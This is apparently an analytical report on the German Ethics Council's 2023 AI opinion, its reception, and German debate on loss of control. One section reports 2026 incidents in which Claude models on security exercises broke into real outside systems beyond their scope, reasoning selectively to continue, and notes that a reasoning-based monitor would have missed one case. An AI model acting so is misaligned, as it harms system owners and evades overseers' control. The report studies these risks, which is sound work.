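The Council also values human work for different reasons than Kulveit and colleagues do. The Council wants human teachers because education requires a meeting between people. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, teachers also matter because a state that needs them has to keep them reasonably content. Someone could live thoughtfully and answer for what they do, and so retain authorship in the Council's sense, in a country where citizens no longer had any influence over the government.

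*Who's in Charge* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's actual use of language models and tries to connect the individual and social scales. It predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. It also argues that disempowerment in a particular situation can't be reduced to diminished agency. If that is right, a test of authorship may miss part of the problem even when applied to a single user.

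### The case against extending it

The test examines one use of AI at a time, since the Council judges delegation by its context. Every hospital could pass the test with its own diagnostic program, until hardly anyone in the country could diagnose without one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* describes more generally how decisions that are reasonable individually can together weaken the institutions through which people object and change course. The Council includes dependence and lost skills among its general themes in Part III, but it makes nobody responsible for adding up what society has delegated and sets no limit on the total.

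Probability and scale are also hard to account for under the authorship test. The Deutscher Ethikrat says that people often can't foresee the consequences of what they do, so anyone assigning responsibility must take risk into account (p. 142), but it doesn't say how. Suppose one program makes 10,000 clerks slightly less practised at their work, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting off the electricity in a country of 80 million people for a month. The first program clearly diminishes the clerks' authorship, while the second will most likely diminish nobody's and may help the engineers who use it. Yet the expected number of people affected by the second program is 80,000, eight times the number for the first, and a month without electricity is also a much worse harm.

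The authorship test starts when someone hands an activity to a machine, and a model in training may not yet have been given one. The Council does, however, count people who plan, invent and develop technology among those who can be responsible (pp. 142–143). Its concept of action also covers negligence, such as a programming error that later injures someone on the road, if the programmer could have foreseen and avoided it (p. 138). The Council adds that AI systems would turn out differently if people with other values and interests helped to design them (p. 167).

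*Superintelligence Strategy* lists two routes to loss of control besides dependence. Someone could deliberately release a powerful system, or automated AI research could advance faster than its safeguards. Deliberate release is a form of misuse, and the authorship test adds little to the obvious objection to it. The test applies well to automated research, because a company that lets AI do its research has delegated a human activity. One could ask whether the researchers still understand the work and can redirect it, much as the Council asks about doctors. However, the Council didn't include AI laboratories among the fields it examined.

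The most serious difficulty is that the Council treats replacement as something people decide (p. 181). That description fits each step of gradual disempowerment quite well, since a manager approves every replacement, even though nobody approves their combined effect. But it doesn't cover a system that acts beyond what people delegated to it. The Council contrasts intended delegation with gradual habituation (p. 184), and a model that suddenly does something its operators neither chose nor got used to fits neither category.

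The authorship test will not predict what a machine might do, because it covers only what people decide and get used to. The other gaps are easier to fill. A parliament could require regular reports on what public offices have delegated, and risk analysts could add estimates of probability and severity without contradicting the opinion.

### Does a machine have to act to be dangerous?

The Council reserves the word "action" for human beings, but in chapter 4 it also describes other views of what can act. Actor-network theory, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, uses a very weak concept of action that covers many kinds of things, including machines. The Council grants that this helps observers notice effects of technology that they tend to miss with a stricter concept, but objects that it leaves responsibility unclear (pp. 172–173).

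The German sociologist Werner Rammert looks for a middle way. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln*, start from a gap between classical sociology, in which only people can act, and the looser way people talk about software agents and robots that work for them. They ask whether it makes sense to restrict action to the intended behaviour of conscious human beings. Rammert's answer is to speak of agency as distributed, and the subtitle of Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, names humans, machines and programs as the parties that share it. The Council reports that he distinguishes three levels (pp. 174–175):

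1. Causality: being able to bring about a change.
2. Contingency: being able to do otherwise.
3. Intentionality: being able to interpret and steer one's own behaviour.

Technology can reach the first two levels. A program that sorts job applications "chooses" between alternatives, and its choice makes a difference to the applicants. Rammert reserves intentionality for people, so only people can be responsible.

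The scheme separates blame from danger, which are easy to confuse under the Council's narrower concept of action. (Applying the scheme to danger is this report's analysis, not the Council's.) A system only has to cause a change to do harm, but it becomes hard to control when it can also do otherwise. A fence will stop a falling rock, but a program with many ways of reaching a result may find another when someone blocks the first. The Council remarks that a chess computer seems to "want" to win (p. 170, translated), but knowing that it wants nothing does not help a player beat it.

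Contingency comes in degrees. Even a thermostat has some, since it can switch the heating on or off, but the danger grows with the number of options a system has and how far it can pursue them without a person stepping in. If training produced a pattern of misleading outputs, the operators would be misled whether or not there was any intention to deceive them.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further than Rammert and separates moral agency from moral responsibility. According to the Council's summary (p. 175), he holds that a system needs only interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity to be an agent, but needs intentions to be responsible. The Council admits that such theories can conflict with its own chapter 3. But it maintains that machines are not genuine actors, "at any rate" at the present stage of development (p. 176, translated).

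The Council could keep this position and still study dangerous machines. In a footnote on page 135, it says that whether to explain an action by its purposes or its causes depends on the context, not on which explanation is true. Ethics and law deal mainly with purposes. Engineers who have to keep a power station running are interested in causes, and they can investigate what a program might do without deciding whether its behavior counts as action.

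### The agent incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August.

The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person intervened between steps.

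Anthropic found that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify going on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It found no coordination between models, no concealment and no goals beyond the task.

This is the developer's own account, published when an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR had been agreed but not yet carried out. Anthropic revised its first account, however, in a way that made its models look worse. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

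The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four independent model failures. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but says that a model should behave well even when other safeguards fail. A separate case supports taking the models' behaviour seriously. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model took unauthorised actions when testers had deliberately given it internet access.

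Anthropic's assessment doesn't mention the Council or Rammert, so applying their ideas to it is original analysis. The authorship test is useful here because applying it requires identifying whose authorship is at stake. The testers wanted to learn what the models could do, while the owners of the outside systems bore the harm and had no say in the exercises. Under the Council's analysis of responsibility, the people who built and ran the exercises are clearly answerable to those owners, and the models' statements about a simulation don't excuse anyone.

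The authorship test also draws attention to a decision that nobody had deliberately delegated, namely whether a target was real and whether the exercise permitted an attack on it. The instructions did not state which systems were in scope, so the models made that decision by default. If the testers had asked beforehand which person would make it, as the Council's approach requires, they might have noticed the gap.

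But the test would probably have approved the exercise as planned, since it was not supposed to affect anyone outside and it helped people understand the models. The test also doesn't account for differences between the models that matter a great deal for control. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. One model became much less likely to continue when clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack. Another stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. A third had stopped during the actual incident once it recognised that the systems were real, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Under the Council's view, all three are tools for which people are responsible, but someone deciding which of them to connect to a network also needs to know how they differ.

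These reruns illustrate Rammert's second level almost literally, since the same model could continue or stop from the same point. Anthropic's definition of recklessness describes a tendency in behaviour and doesn't depend on intention either. When the company also recreated one incident as a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these figures apply outside a simulation, but judging risk requires frequencies of this kind, which play no part in the authorship test.

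The incidents were not a complete loss of control, because nobody tried and failed to stop the models. People didn't know what was happening, in one case for about seven months. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. However, another kind of automated monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident because it would have classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The Council's warning about automation bias applies directly here, since people who rely on such a monitor have delegated part of their supervision to a machine.

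## How was the opinion received in Germany?

The press reported the opinion with little criticism, four parliamentary groups had the Council explain it to them, and at least one medical ethicist passed its medical recommendations on to doctors. The writer Thomas Klikauer made the sharpest complaint, which was that the opinion said nothing about weapons.

These findings come from a general web search for press coverage and doctors' reactions. The search did not cover academic reviews, Bundestag papers, or statements by teachers, churches and data protection authorities, any of which may discuss the opinion at length.

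### What the headlines said

The German news agency dpa reported on the day of publication that the Council had called for "strict limits" on AI. The rest of its report, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried in English as *German Ethics Council*, is much more positive than that opening. According to dpa, the Council encourages the use of AI in medicine, where it could make diagnoses more precise and ease staff shortages. In public administration, the Council wants protection against discrimination, attention to individual cases, and rights to inspect and object.

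The report covers only two of the Council's four fields, leaving out schools and social media. It also omits the condition that a staff shortage cannot justify replacing doctors completely. "Strict limits" is a poor description of the opinion, which gives no general answer to how much people should delegate.

Andrian Kreye of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* took a different message from the opinion, that AI must remain a tool under human control, according to a 21 March entry in Perlentaucher's *Ethikrat*, an archive of German press summaries. His wording sounds closer to the debate about loss of control than the opinion's does.

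Three days later Perlentaucher summarised an article by Björn Hayer in the *Frankfurter Rundschau*. Hayer welcomed the opinion as the legacy of the Enlightenment, and wrote that AI should extend what people can do, for example by analysing large amounts of data. He cited the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who described media as extensions of human beings. (McLuhan also thought that these extensions dull the abilities they extend, which fits the Council's worry about lost skills.) Perlentaucher contrasts Hayer with the columnist Sascha Lobo, saying that Hayer trusts people far more than machines.

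*AI* (2023), an article published on 4 April on deutschland.de, a portal that presents Germany to readers abroad, describes the Council as warning against "indiscriminate enthusiasm". Its headline uses the phrase "risks and possible side effects", which Germans know from advertisements for medicines. The comparison with medicine is fair, because the Council wants patients to have access to AI that has proved superior.

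Much of the simplification began with the Council itself. Its flyer used a statement by Buyx as a slogan: AI must not replace the human being. On the same flyer, the Council made the weaker and more accurate statement that delegation should "in principle" (translated) expand people's capacity to act. Buyx also said that AI must expand human "Entfaltung" (development or flourishing), which dpa translated as "development". The dpa report does not mention authorship.

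Klikauer's article mentions authorship but ends by turning the opinion's test into three principles: AI must expand human development, must not diminish it, and should not replace human beings. The opinion contains no general rule against replacing people.

Armin Grunwald, a member of the Council, summarized the opinion better in a press release from his institute in Karlsruhe, which quotes him as insisting that people continue to have the final word (Moosmüller, 2023, *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence*). He also saw "diverse potential" for AI to improve people's decisions and actions by analyzing data and helping to prepare decisions. However, the Council's discussion of the Austrian system for job seekers shows that it does not consider a human final word sufficient.

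It is hard to tell how long the newspapers stayed interested. As of June 2026, the newest entries under the Council's name in Perlentaucher's archive dated from the week of the opinion's publication, but the archive may have stopped indexing the subject, since the Council kept working and publishing. Earlier entries show that German commentators were willing to attack the Council. In September 2022, the medical ethicist Bettina Schöne-Seifert wrote very critically in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* about the Council's opinion on assisted suicide. The call for people to stay responsible for machines gave commentators little to dispute compared with suicide or compulsory vaccination.

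### Parliament and government

Almost all parliamentary groups asked to hear about the opinion, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), the annual report that the Council must submit by law. The report lists these meetings:

| Date in 2023 | Audience | Who presented |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March and 8 May | Social Democrats (SPD) | Alena Buyx |
| 29 March | The Left | Alena Buyx |
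| 27 April | Greens | Alena Buyx |
| 5 July | Health Committee | Judith Simon |
| 6 and 20 September | Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | Alena Buyx |
| 19 September | Parliamentary evening for all members | The Council |
| 18 October | Commission on the Bundestag's own information technology | Alena Buyx |

The list includes neither the far-right AfD nor the liberal FDP. The FDP's absence is more surprising because the party belonged to the governing coalition and held the ministries for digital affairs and research. It is unclear from the annual report whether the two groups did not ask for a meeting or could not find a date. The report also lists no meeting with the digital affairs committee. The only specialist committee that heard about the opinion was the health committee, which covers the Council's traditional field.

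A lively discussion followed the presentation at the parliamentary evening, and Buyx thanked the members of parliament for their great interest. They also asked about prenatal diagnosis, personal responsibility and tolerance in a democracy, so their interest was partly in the Council itself. The annual report does not record what any of them thought of the authorship test.

The invitations show that politicians wanted to understand the opinion, but not that they used it. On 6 July, the day after Simon spoke to the Health Committee, the Bundestag debated the EU's planned AI Act. In November the research ministry published an action plan on AI with eleven fields of action and 1.6 billion euros of investment. The plan was meant to strengthen research, increase the use of AI from Germany and the EU, and promote AI in health care and education. The Council describes both events in its review of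 the year's public debate, but does not claim that the opinion influenced either.

The Deutscher Ethikrat also describes its contacts with the government, which took place mostly in advisory bodies and at conferences. In June, for example, Buyx gave the keynote speech at the health ministry's conference on health data. The council mentions no official reply to the opinion.

Health data is also the field where the opinion is easiest to connect with legislation, but at most it supported something the government already intended to do. The Council had complained about overly strict readings of data protection rules, and on 15 November 2023 Buyx answered questions at the Health Committee's hearing on a bill to open health data to research. The Bundestag passed the bill a month later, which set up a central office for access to research data, among other things. However, the bill was already in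 preparation when the opinion came out, and the Council had been arguing about health data since 2017.

### Doctors and auditors

In May 2023 Gerald Quitterer, president of the Bavarian medical association, applied Buyx's slogan to his own profession in an editorial titled *Künstliche Intelligenz kann Ärztinnen und Ärzte nicht ersetzen* ("Artificial intelligence cannot replace doctors"). Quitterer (2023) argues that tools such as ChatGPT only recombine what already exists and are not really capable of innovation. He adds that AI developers will run out of good human-written text within a few years and will then train their models more and more on text produced by models. He calls this "Textinzest" (textual incest) and a declaration of intellectual bankruptcy.

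The editorial agrees with the Council's conclusion, but its argument does not depend on the opinion. Quitterer's reasons are also more likely to become outdated, because they concern the limits of the technology in 2023, and the claim about innovation no longer holds. The Council's main reason, that patients need a responsible person, would still apply if the technology were excellent.

Dominik Groß, who heads the institute for the history, theory and ethics of medicine at RWTH Aachen University, used the opinion in a warning about automation bias. The journal of the Ärztekammer Nordrhein, the Rhineland's medical association, reported his warning in 2024. He wanted doctors to counter the bias by using their own methodological expertise and carefully checking whether a machine's results are plausible, and he cited the Council's demand of March 2023. He also feared that doctors would lose practical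 skills, such as examining a patient with a stethoscope or by touch.

Groß followed the Council's text closely. His warning uses the same German phrase as the Council's seventh recommendation on medicine, "haptisch-praktisches Erfahrungswissen", which means experience gained by touch and practice. In slides that the Ärztekammer Nordrhein published, he goes through the Council's medical recommendations one by one. He adds that doctors and patients must also be able to trust manufacturers, and he thinks this trust grows when developers take users' concerns and wishes into account in designing a product.

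Groß brought the Council's recommendations to practising doctors through their professional association. This is the clearest case of later use, but it is modest, because advice in a journal or a lecture is not binding and does not show that any hospital changed its procedures. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2025) has since published its own statement on AI in medicine, prepared by a working group of physicians, but the shared subject alone does not show that the statement resulted from the Council's work.

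The German, Austrian and Swiss ethics councils also discussed loss of skill when they met in Vienna in October 2023, where Simon spoke for the German side. Some participants warned that if radiologists lose the ability to read images, nobody will be left to check AI's diagnoses. Others pointed out that new technology can also increase skills.

The participants in Vienna were also concerned that companies invest large sums in medical AI while other areas of medical research and care lack funds, which raises questions of justice and of concentrated power. This problem is hard to detect with the authorship test, because a diagnostic program might expand the options of every doctor and patient who uses it and still take money from something patients needed more.

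Outside medicine, the institute of German auditors (IDW) welcomed the Council's view of the relationship between people and AI, according to the PwC headline *IDW begrüßt Auffassung des Deutschen Ethikrats zum Verhältnis von Mensch und KI*. Auditors sign off on the accounts they examine, so they have an interest in the Council's principle that a person remains responsible even when software does the preparatory work.

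### Schools and the arrival of ChatGPT

The Council returned to education on 13 December 2023 with an online event about ChatGPT in the classroom, which more than 1,000 people watched. In the transcript (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, a theologian on the Council, opens with a warning from the education expert Gottfried Böhme. He thought AI was breaking the backbone of school as we know it and was a far bigger change than the invention of the pocket calculator.

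Two outside experts responded to the opinion. Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, said an education strategy urgently needed to address the potential and limits of AI in schools. Felicitas Macgilchrist, a professor of digital education in Oldenburg, saw the first signs of problematic consequences and concluded that society had to rethink how it uses, develops, regulates and finances AI. Both addressed matters beyond what a single school can decide about its tools, and neither spoke for teachers as a group.

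The event is relevant to an obvious objection to the opinion, that it came too late for ChatGPT. The chapter on schools deals at length with software that adapts exercises or observes pupils, but in the spring of 2023 many teachers had the more basic question of what to do about essays that pupils had generated with AI.

In its annual report, the Council says that the timing of the opinion could not have been better. That is true of public attention, but it does not answer the objection. Simon gave a better reply at the event, where she said that the requirement to expand people's options and the conditions for responsible action applies to generative AI in particular. The test works here. A pupil who lets a chatbot write an essay has delegated the thinking that the essay was supposed to train, while a pupil who asks it to criticise a draft may learn more than before. The opinion lacks detailed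 guidance for such cases, and by holding the event the Council more or less acknowledged that there was more to say.

### Too sharp a line, or too general a rule?

Two further objections concern the opinion's philosophy and usefulness. The first is that the Council separates human beings from machines too sharply. When Grunwald presented the opinion to the British and French ethics councils in London in September 2023, participants raised the question of whether consciousness belongs only to human beings or could also be ascribed to machines. They also worried that the growing use of AI might reduce the diversity of language and art.

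Council members have defended the line with different degrees of firmness. Julian Nida-Rümelin's summary, which the Council repeats in its annual report, is more careful than Buyx's plain "no" to the press. He says that features of human intelligence and reason cannot be transferred to machines "ohne Weiteres" ("just like that"). Both the majority and the minority on the Council could accept this sentence, since it leaves open whether the transfer is impossible or merely more difficult than people think. It is hard for a critic to fault, but only because it gives up the stronger claim that the transfer is impossible.

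The second objection is that the opinion is too general to guide anyone. Grunwald answers in Moosmüller that each application needs its own ethical care, with attention to its circumstances. This defends the lack of a general formula quite well, but it is less helpful to an official who has examined the circumstances and still does not know how much lost skill is too much.

The foreign councils were more interested in institutions. At the end of the London meeting, members of all three councils called for democratic countries to set minimum standards for AI together, possibly with the help of an international body. At a larger European meeting in Madrid in November, participants again wanted international rules and suggested a UN body. These proposals largely go beyond the opinion.

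### Did anyone miss catastrophic risk?

In *Germany's Ethics Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Countercurrents, 2023), Klikauer finds it remarkable that the council says nothing about AI-guided weapons, given that Germany started two world wars and had just delivered tanks to Ukraine. He otherwise describes the opinion with some sympathy, especially its demand for tougher regulation of online platforms.

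The Council could reasonably defend the missing chapter by saying that its four fields were only examples. But its members knew of the issue, because Ulrike von Luxburg had raised it at the public hearing. They could also easily have applied the question of whose authorship shrinks. A soldier with seconds to confirm a target proposed by a machine is in a much worse position than a caseworker with a risk score, and the person targeted has no right to object.

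Klikauer's complaint is about the use of AI in war. He does not mention loss of control or extinction, and AI-guided weapons need not cause harm on a catastrophic scale. In the other press, medical and professional responses described here, no one criticises or praises the Council for leaving out catastrophic risk. This does not mean they agreed with the omission, since a dpa reporter summarising recommendations on the day of publication had no reason to look for a missing topic, and doctors would have focused on the chapter on medicine. Scholars in philosophy, law or technology studies would be more likely to notice the gap, but the search did not cover their reviews.

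Some German authors who did worry about large-scale dangers wrote about them without mentioning the Council's opinion. One was Stefan Hügel, who chairs both the Humanistische Union, a civil rights organisation, and an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. His *„Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar“* surveys the risks of AI, from surveillance and discrimination to autonomous weapons and an accidental nuclear war set off by a faulty warning system. It discusses the Austrian system for job seekers that the Council condemned, and it cites the final report of the Bundestag's commission on AI. But its example of expert bodies' work on ethics is the Asilomar AI Principles, which an international conference in California drew up in 2017.

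## How did Council members and their German critics respond to warnings of extinction?

The dangers that the Council had set aside in a footnote were in the headlines within ten days of its opinion. Several members and one former chair later discussed the warnings or the new language models in interviews, lectures and articles. They were speaking for themselves, not for the Council.

### The two statements

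The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March 2023 and released it a week later. The signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Musk and Wozniak were among the first to sign. The letter had 30,000 signatures by 5 May, according to the blog post *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023).

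The same post quotes the letter's main complaint, that developers were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. The letter also raised worries about propaganda and lost jobs, so people could sign it without expecting machines to take over. The blogger, who had signed, said that others may have signed for different reasons.

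At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) reports some 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They didn't ask for a pause or any other particular measure. One can agree with the statement and still oppose a pause, or favour a pause because of disinformation while finding extinction far-fetched.

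### Judith Simon: annoyed with the developers

Simon, who had chaired the working group behind the opinion, gave the fullest answer in *„KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument“* (2023), published at the end of the year in the German foreign policy magazine IP. She was "very torn" (translated) about the two statements. Her first impulse in March had been that a pause button would be good, realistic or not, because she too felt that events were overrunning everyone. She knew some of the first signatories from joint research, but she didn't trust others, such as Musk, because he had an AI project and interests of his own.

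She shared many others' concerns about data protection, bias and discrimination. She did not believe in the scenario in which AI takes over the world, and she thought that many of the signatories didn't either but had signed to send a signal.

She called the May statement a great annoyance and "simply absurd" (translated). She said the people who had pushed ChatGPT onto the market were now behaving as if they had nothing to do with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, particularly irritated her because he treated AI as a force of nature when it was his company's product and his responsibility.

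Simon's complaint applies the opinion's account of responsibility to a chief executive, and it is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't settle whether the warning was true. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, also signed the May statement, and neither was selling ChatGPT. The magazine's interviewers had also described the statement as a second call to suspend training for six months, and Simon answered on that basis. The statement said that governments should take the risk seriously, and launching a product while saying that is a less obvious contradiction than launching it while demanding a halt.

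Simon told IP that she worried less about AI developing by itself than about people who release immature technology for profit and leave others to deal with the effects. She attributed the upheaval of 2023 to free access over the internet rather than to any great advance in the underlying technology. That was a reasonable account of ChatGPT's launch but a poor guide to where AI was heading, because the models themselves have improved enormously since then.

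Simon called AI both very useful and very dangerous because it has so many uses, from weather forecasts to drones and automatic weapons. She found it unsettling that two very large countries were competing over it, and she wanted penalties high enough to hurt and, in the end, a global agreement. The March letter also objected to competition, in the form of an out-of-control race between companies. Simon's view was therefore closer to the letter's on the cause of the problem than on how bad it could get.

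Urs Gasser, an expert on technology governance in Munich who did not belong to the Council, made the distraction argument more directly. In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he set out important questions that he thought the letter deflected attention from, and argued for a technical inspection agency for AI. The distraction argument assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. This is plausible for newspaper space but less so for institutions, because an inspection agency of the kind Gasser wanted could test a model both for discrimination and for help with weapons.

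### Alena Buyx: a wake-up call, but no "Schwarzenegger-style" threat

Buyx, who chaired the Council, was friendlier to those who gave the warnings. She wrote in the Council's newsletter (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023) that she had not expected ChatGPT and similar tools to enter daily life with such force. She found what they could already do fascinating and "somewhat uncanny" (translated).

Buyx later discussed the developers' warnings on two television channels. The Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine summarized her remarks in a short undated piece, *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence*. It mentions OpenAI's chief executive among those giving the warnings, so she was probably responding to the May statement, which Altman signed, rather than the March letter, which he didn't. She took the warnings as a wake-up call that there were already major challenges, and added that a legal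 framework existed and that work on new rules was under way.

By saying "already", Buyx changed the subject slightly. The signatories had warned of something that might happen, and she treated their warning as a reason to deal with what was happening. The red lines she wanted reflect the same shift. Her example is that AI should not replace humans, whereas people who fear loss of control usually want to prohibit particular abilities or behaviours, such as a model copying itself without permission. According to the Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine, she also described AI as developing rapidly and "to a certain extent, on its own". This fits poorly with the opinion, in which the Council rejects technological determinism, and is close to the talk of a natural force that had annoyed Simon.

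After leaving the Council, Buyx discussed the matter again in a public lecture in Heilbronn, reported by PresseBox. She found the debate hysterical. Some people expected AI to solve climate change and others saw it as the biggest threat to humanity, "Schwarzenegger-style", but she thought both were wrong. She called AI a true dual-use technology, like nuclear power, with fantastic possibilities and destructive potential. She said the Council had concluded that AI could not become conscious, surpass human intelligence or act with moral responsibility. PresseBox calls this conclusion unanimous, but the opinion's footnotes record a minority view.

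Of the members discussed here, Buyx comes closest to thinking an AI takeover impossible. She argues, as the opinion does, that human intelligence is embodied and emotional and "takes place live". This supports her "no" only if intelligence means human intelligence.

She went further on misuse than the opinion had. She told her audience that the algorithm that can cure cancer "develops 40,000 toxic bioweapons in six hours". She appears to have meant an experiment published in 2022, in which researchers at an American company reversed the aim of a drug discovery program to search for poisonous molecules. The program generated 40,000 of them in under six hours. These were designs for chemical agents, not biological ones, and nobody made them. The example is still a good one, and it was available a year before the Council published its opinion, whose passage on dual use contains nothing like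 it.

According to PresseBox, Buyx considers bans "absolute nonsense" and wants common global minimum standards. She can hardly have meant every ban, because the same report calls it fortunate that the EU forbids schools to monitor pupils with facial recognition. The comparison with nuclear power also fits poorly with opposition to bans, because Germany had shut down its last reactors in April 2023.

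### Grunwald, Dabrock and Nida-Rümelin

In a KIT statement of 26 March, Armin Grunwald rejected both "utopian expectations" and "fearing the demise of humans" (KIT, 2023). The March letter was not yet public, so he was not replying to it. He preferred to judge each application separately, which places him with those who think talk of extinction is a poor guide to what needs doing, though he did not say extinction was impossible.

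Grunwald had a large-scale worry of his own, that automation bias might slowly erode human autonomy and freedom. He also said that AI "remains a means to ends set by humans". Everyone who fears loss of control would agree with this as a demand, but as a prediction it needs an argument, because they fear precisely that a system might pursue something its makers did not choose. Grunwald based the statement on the Council's image of the human being, which cannot guarantee how a machine will behave.

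Peter Dabrock, a Protestant theologian who chaired the Council until 2020 and so had no part in the finished opinion, wrote about ChatGPT in *Why a responsible design of language models is needed*, a piece for a German expert network on machine learning. He advises against demonising language models or banning them in general. He worries about bias, the decline of individual writing, and a new inequality in which better-off people read texts by humans while the rest make do with "literary crumbs".

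Dabrock doesn't mention extinction, but his opening questions would lead to it if pursued. He asks whether the harm is permanent and irreversible, and whether the models might be a problem more or less independently of how people use them. The second question separates frontier models from the software in the Council's four fields. Dabrock says the answer depends partly on how one expects the technology to develop, then moves on to bias.

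Julian Nida-Rümelin's position is the hardest to determine. In May 2024 he called AI "plagiarism machines without sources", according to the London Speaker Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024). That description is outdated, because models now produce results that were not in any source. The bureau lists a moratorium among the questions he can answer but doesn't print his answer. His digital humanism suggests that he may find the idea of a hostile machine confused, but this is only a guess.

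None of the five gave a probability or a date, so none defended the view that the risk is real but remote. That view would have fit naturally with the opinion's remark that general intelligence was still far off.

### The case for concern, from 2015

Mannino and colleagues had made the opposite case in German in 2015. Their argument about the long term has three steps. First, humans dominate the planet because they are currently the most intelligent species. Second, by the end of the century there will probably be AI systems that exceed human intelligence as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. Third, such systems could in principle have any goals, and human, ethically formed goals are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The future of the planet would then depend on those systems' goals, which could be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future prospects.

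The last step is the weakest, because developers don't draw goals at random from everything possible. We can therefore infer little about which goals their systems will have from the small share that are acceptable. The argument also needs the premise that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend or keep those goals stable. Mannino and colleagues do raise this as a technical question, and most of the later dispute is about it.

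They also make an argument that does not depend on superintelligence. In 2010 trading algorithms interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and some important American shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within minutes before prices recovered. The critics warn that military systems interacting at similar speed would be less likely to return to their original state. The Council had mentioned such crashes only in passing.

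For ordinary AI, Mannino and colleagues adopt four principles from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. People should be able to understand how a system works and predict what it will do, in both cases early enough for the responsible experts to step in with a veto. The system should be hard to manipulate, and it should be clear who is responsible for an accident. The Council wants much of this too, but the condition about time is an interesting addition, because a human's final decision is worth little if it comes after the event.

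The Germans who raised early concerns about AI make fairly moderate proposals. They want manufacturers to be required to invest more in safety, the state to fund research on AI risks, and countries to cooperate as they do in particle physics at CERN. They reject a ban on all risky research as impractical because it would drive the work to countries with lower safety standards. Buyx agrees with them on this point.

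In a passage on statistical forecasts, the critics say the difficulty is to use the strengths of AI without giving up human autonomy of action to the systems. The Council asks nearly the same question, so the two debates in Germany had a common starting point, though neither side made much of it.

The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, a German think tank, connects them differently. Its undated position paper, *Generationengerechte Gestaltung von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, cites works from as late as 2020 and devotes a chapter to strong AI as a danger for future generations. The foundation demands that AI development aim to keep the technology under human control at all times, and that decisions made now not irrevocably narrow the political choices of people born later. On this view, applying the opinion's test of whose authorship shrinks has to include people who don't yet exist.

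The foundation SRzG also argues that strikes worked because employers could not do without the strikers, and that once machines can do the work, workers lose their influence along with their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues later made this mechanism central to their account of gradual disempowerment.

### Researchers and campaigners since 2023

After the two statements, German institutions began to treat loss of control as a subject for research and journalism. On 1 December 2023, four academics from Tübingen, Aachen, Darmstadt and Luleå in Sweden briefed journalists on general AI and alignment at a Science Media Center event, *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023). The title included "superintelligence", one of the two terms the Council had dropped nine months earlier.

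The most substantial German project ran at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe, which Grunwald headed when the opinion came out. He was not on the project team. As ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* explains, the federal research ministry paid for a study in 2024 and 2025 of whether AI could escape human control and endanger humanity. The researchers planned three steps:

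1. a review of the literature, to sort and assess the arguments
2. a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others
3. interviews with experts, to test the results and relate them to Germany

The project description gives a sensible reason for doing this. There are recognised ways to assess AI's effects on an individual or a company, but no consistent approach to systemic or existential risks. The team did not set out to defend the warnings. In one conference paper it asks about "hyping up AI beyond human controllability", and in its 2026 review article it examines the tacit assumptions behind fears of rogue AI. When sceptics list an argument's assumptions, readers can dispute each one, which the Council's footnote did not allow.

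No Council member seems to have had a direct public exchange with a German who warns of extinction. The nearest thing is a 2024 interview with Karl von Wendt by Reinhard Heil, who led the Karlsruhe project. Von Wendt campaigns on AI risk and writes science fiction under the name Karl Olsberg. The two men discuss whether uncontrollable AI could end humanity or permanently restrict what it could become. The second possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because humanity would clearly have lost authorship if it survived with its choices permanently narrowed.

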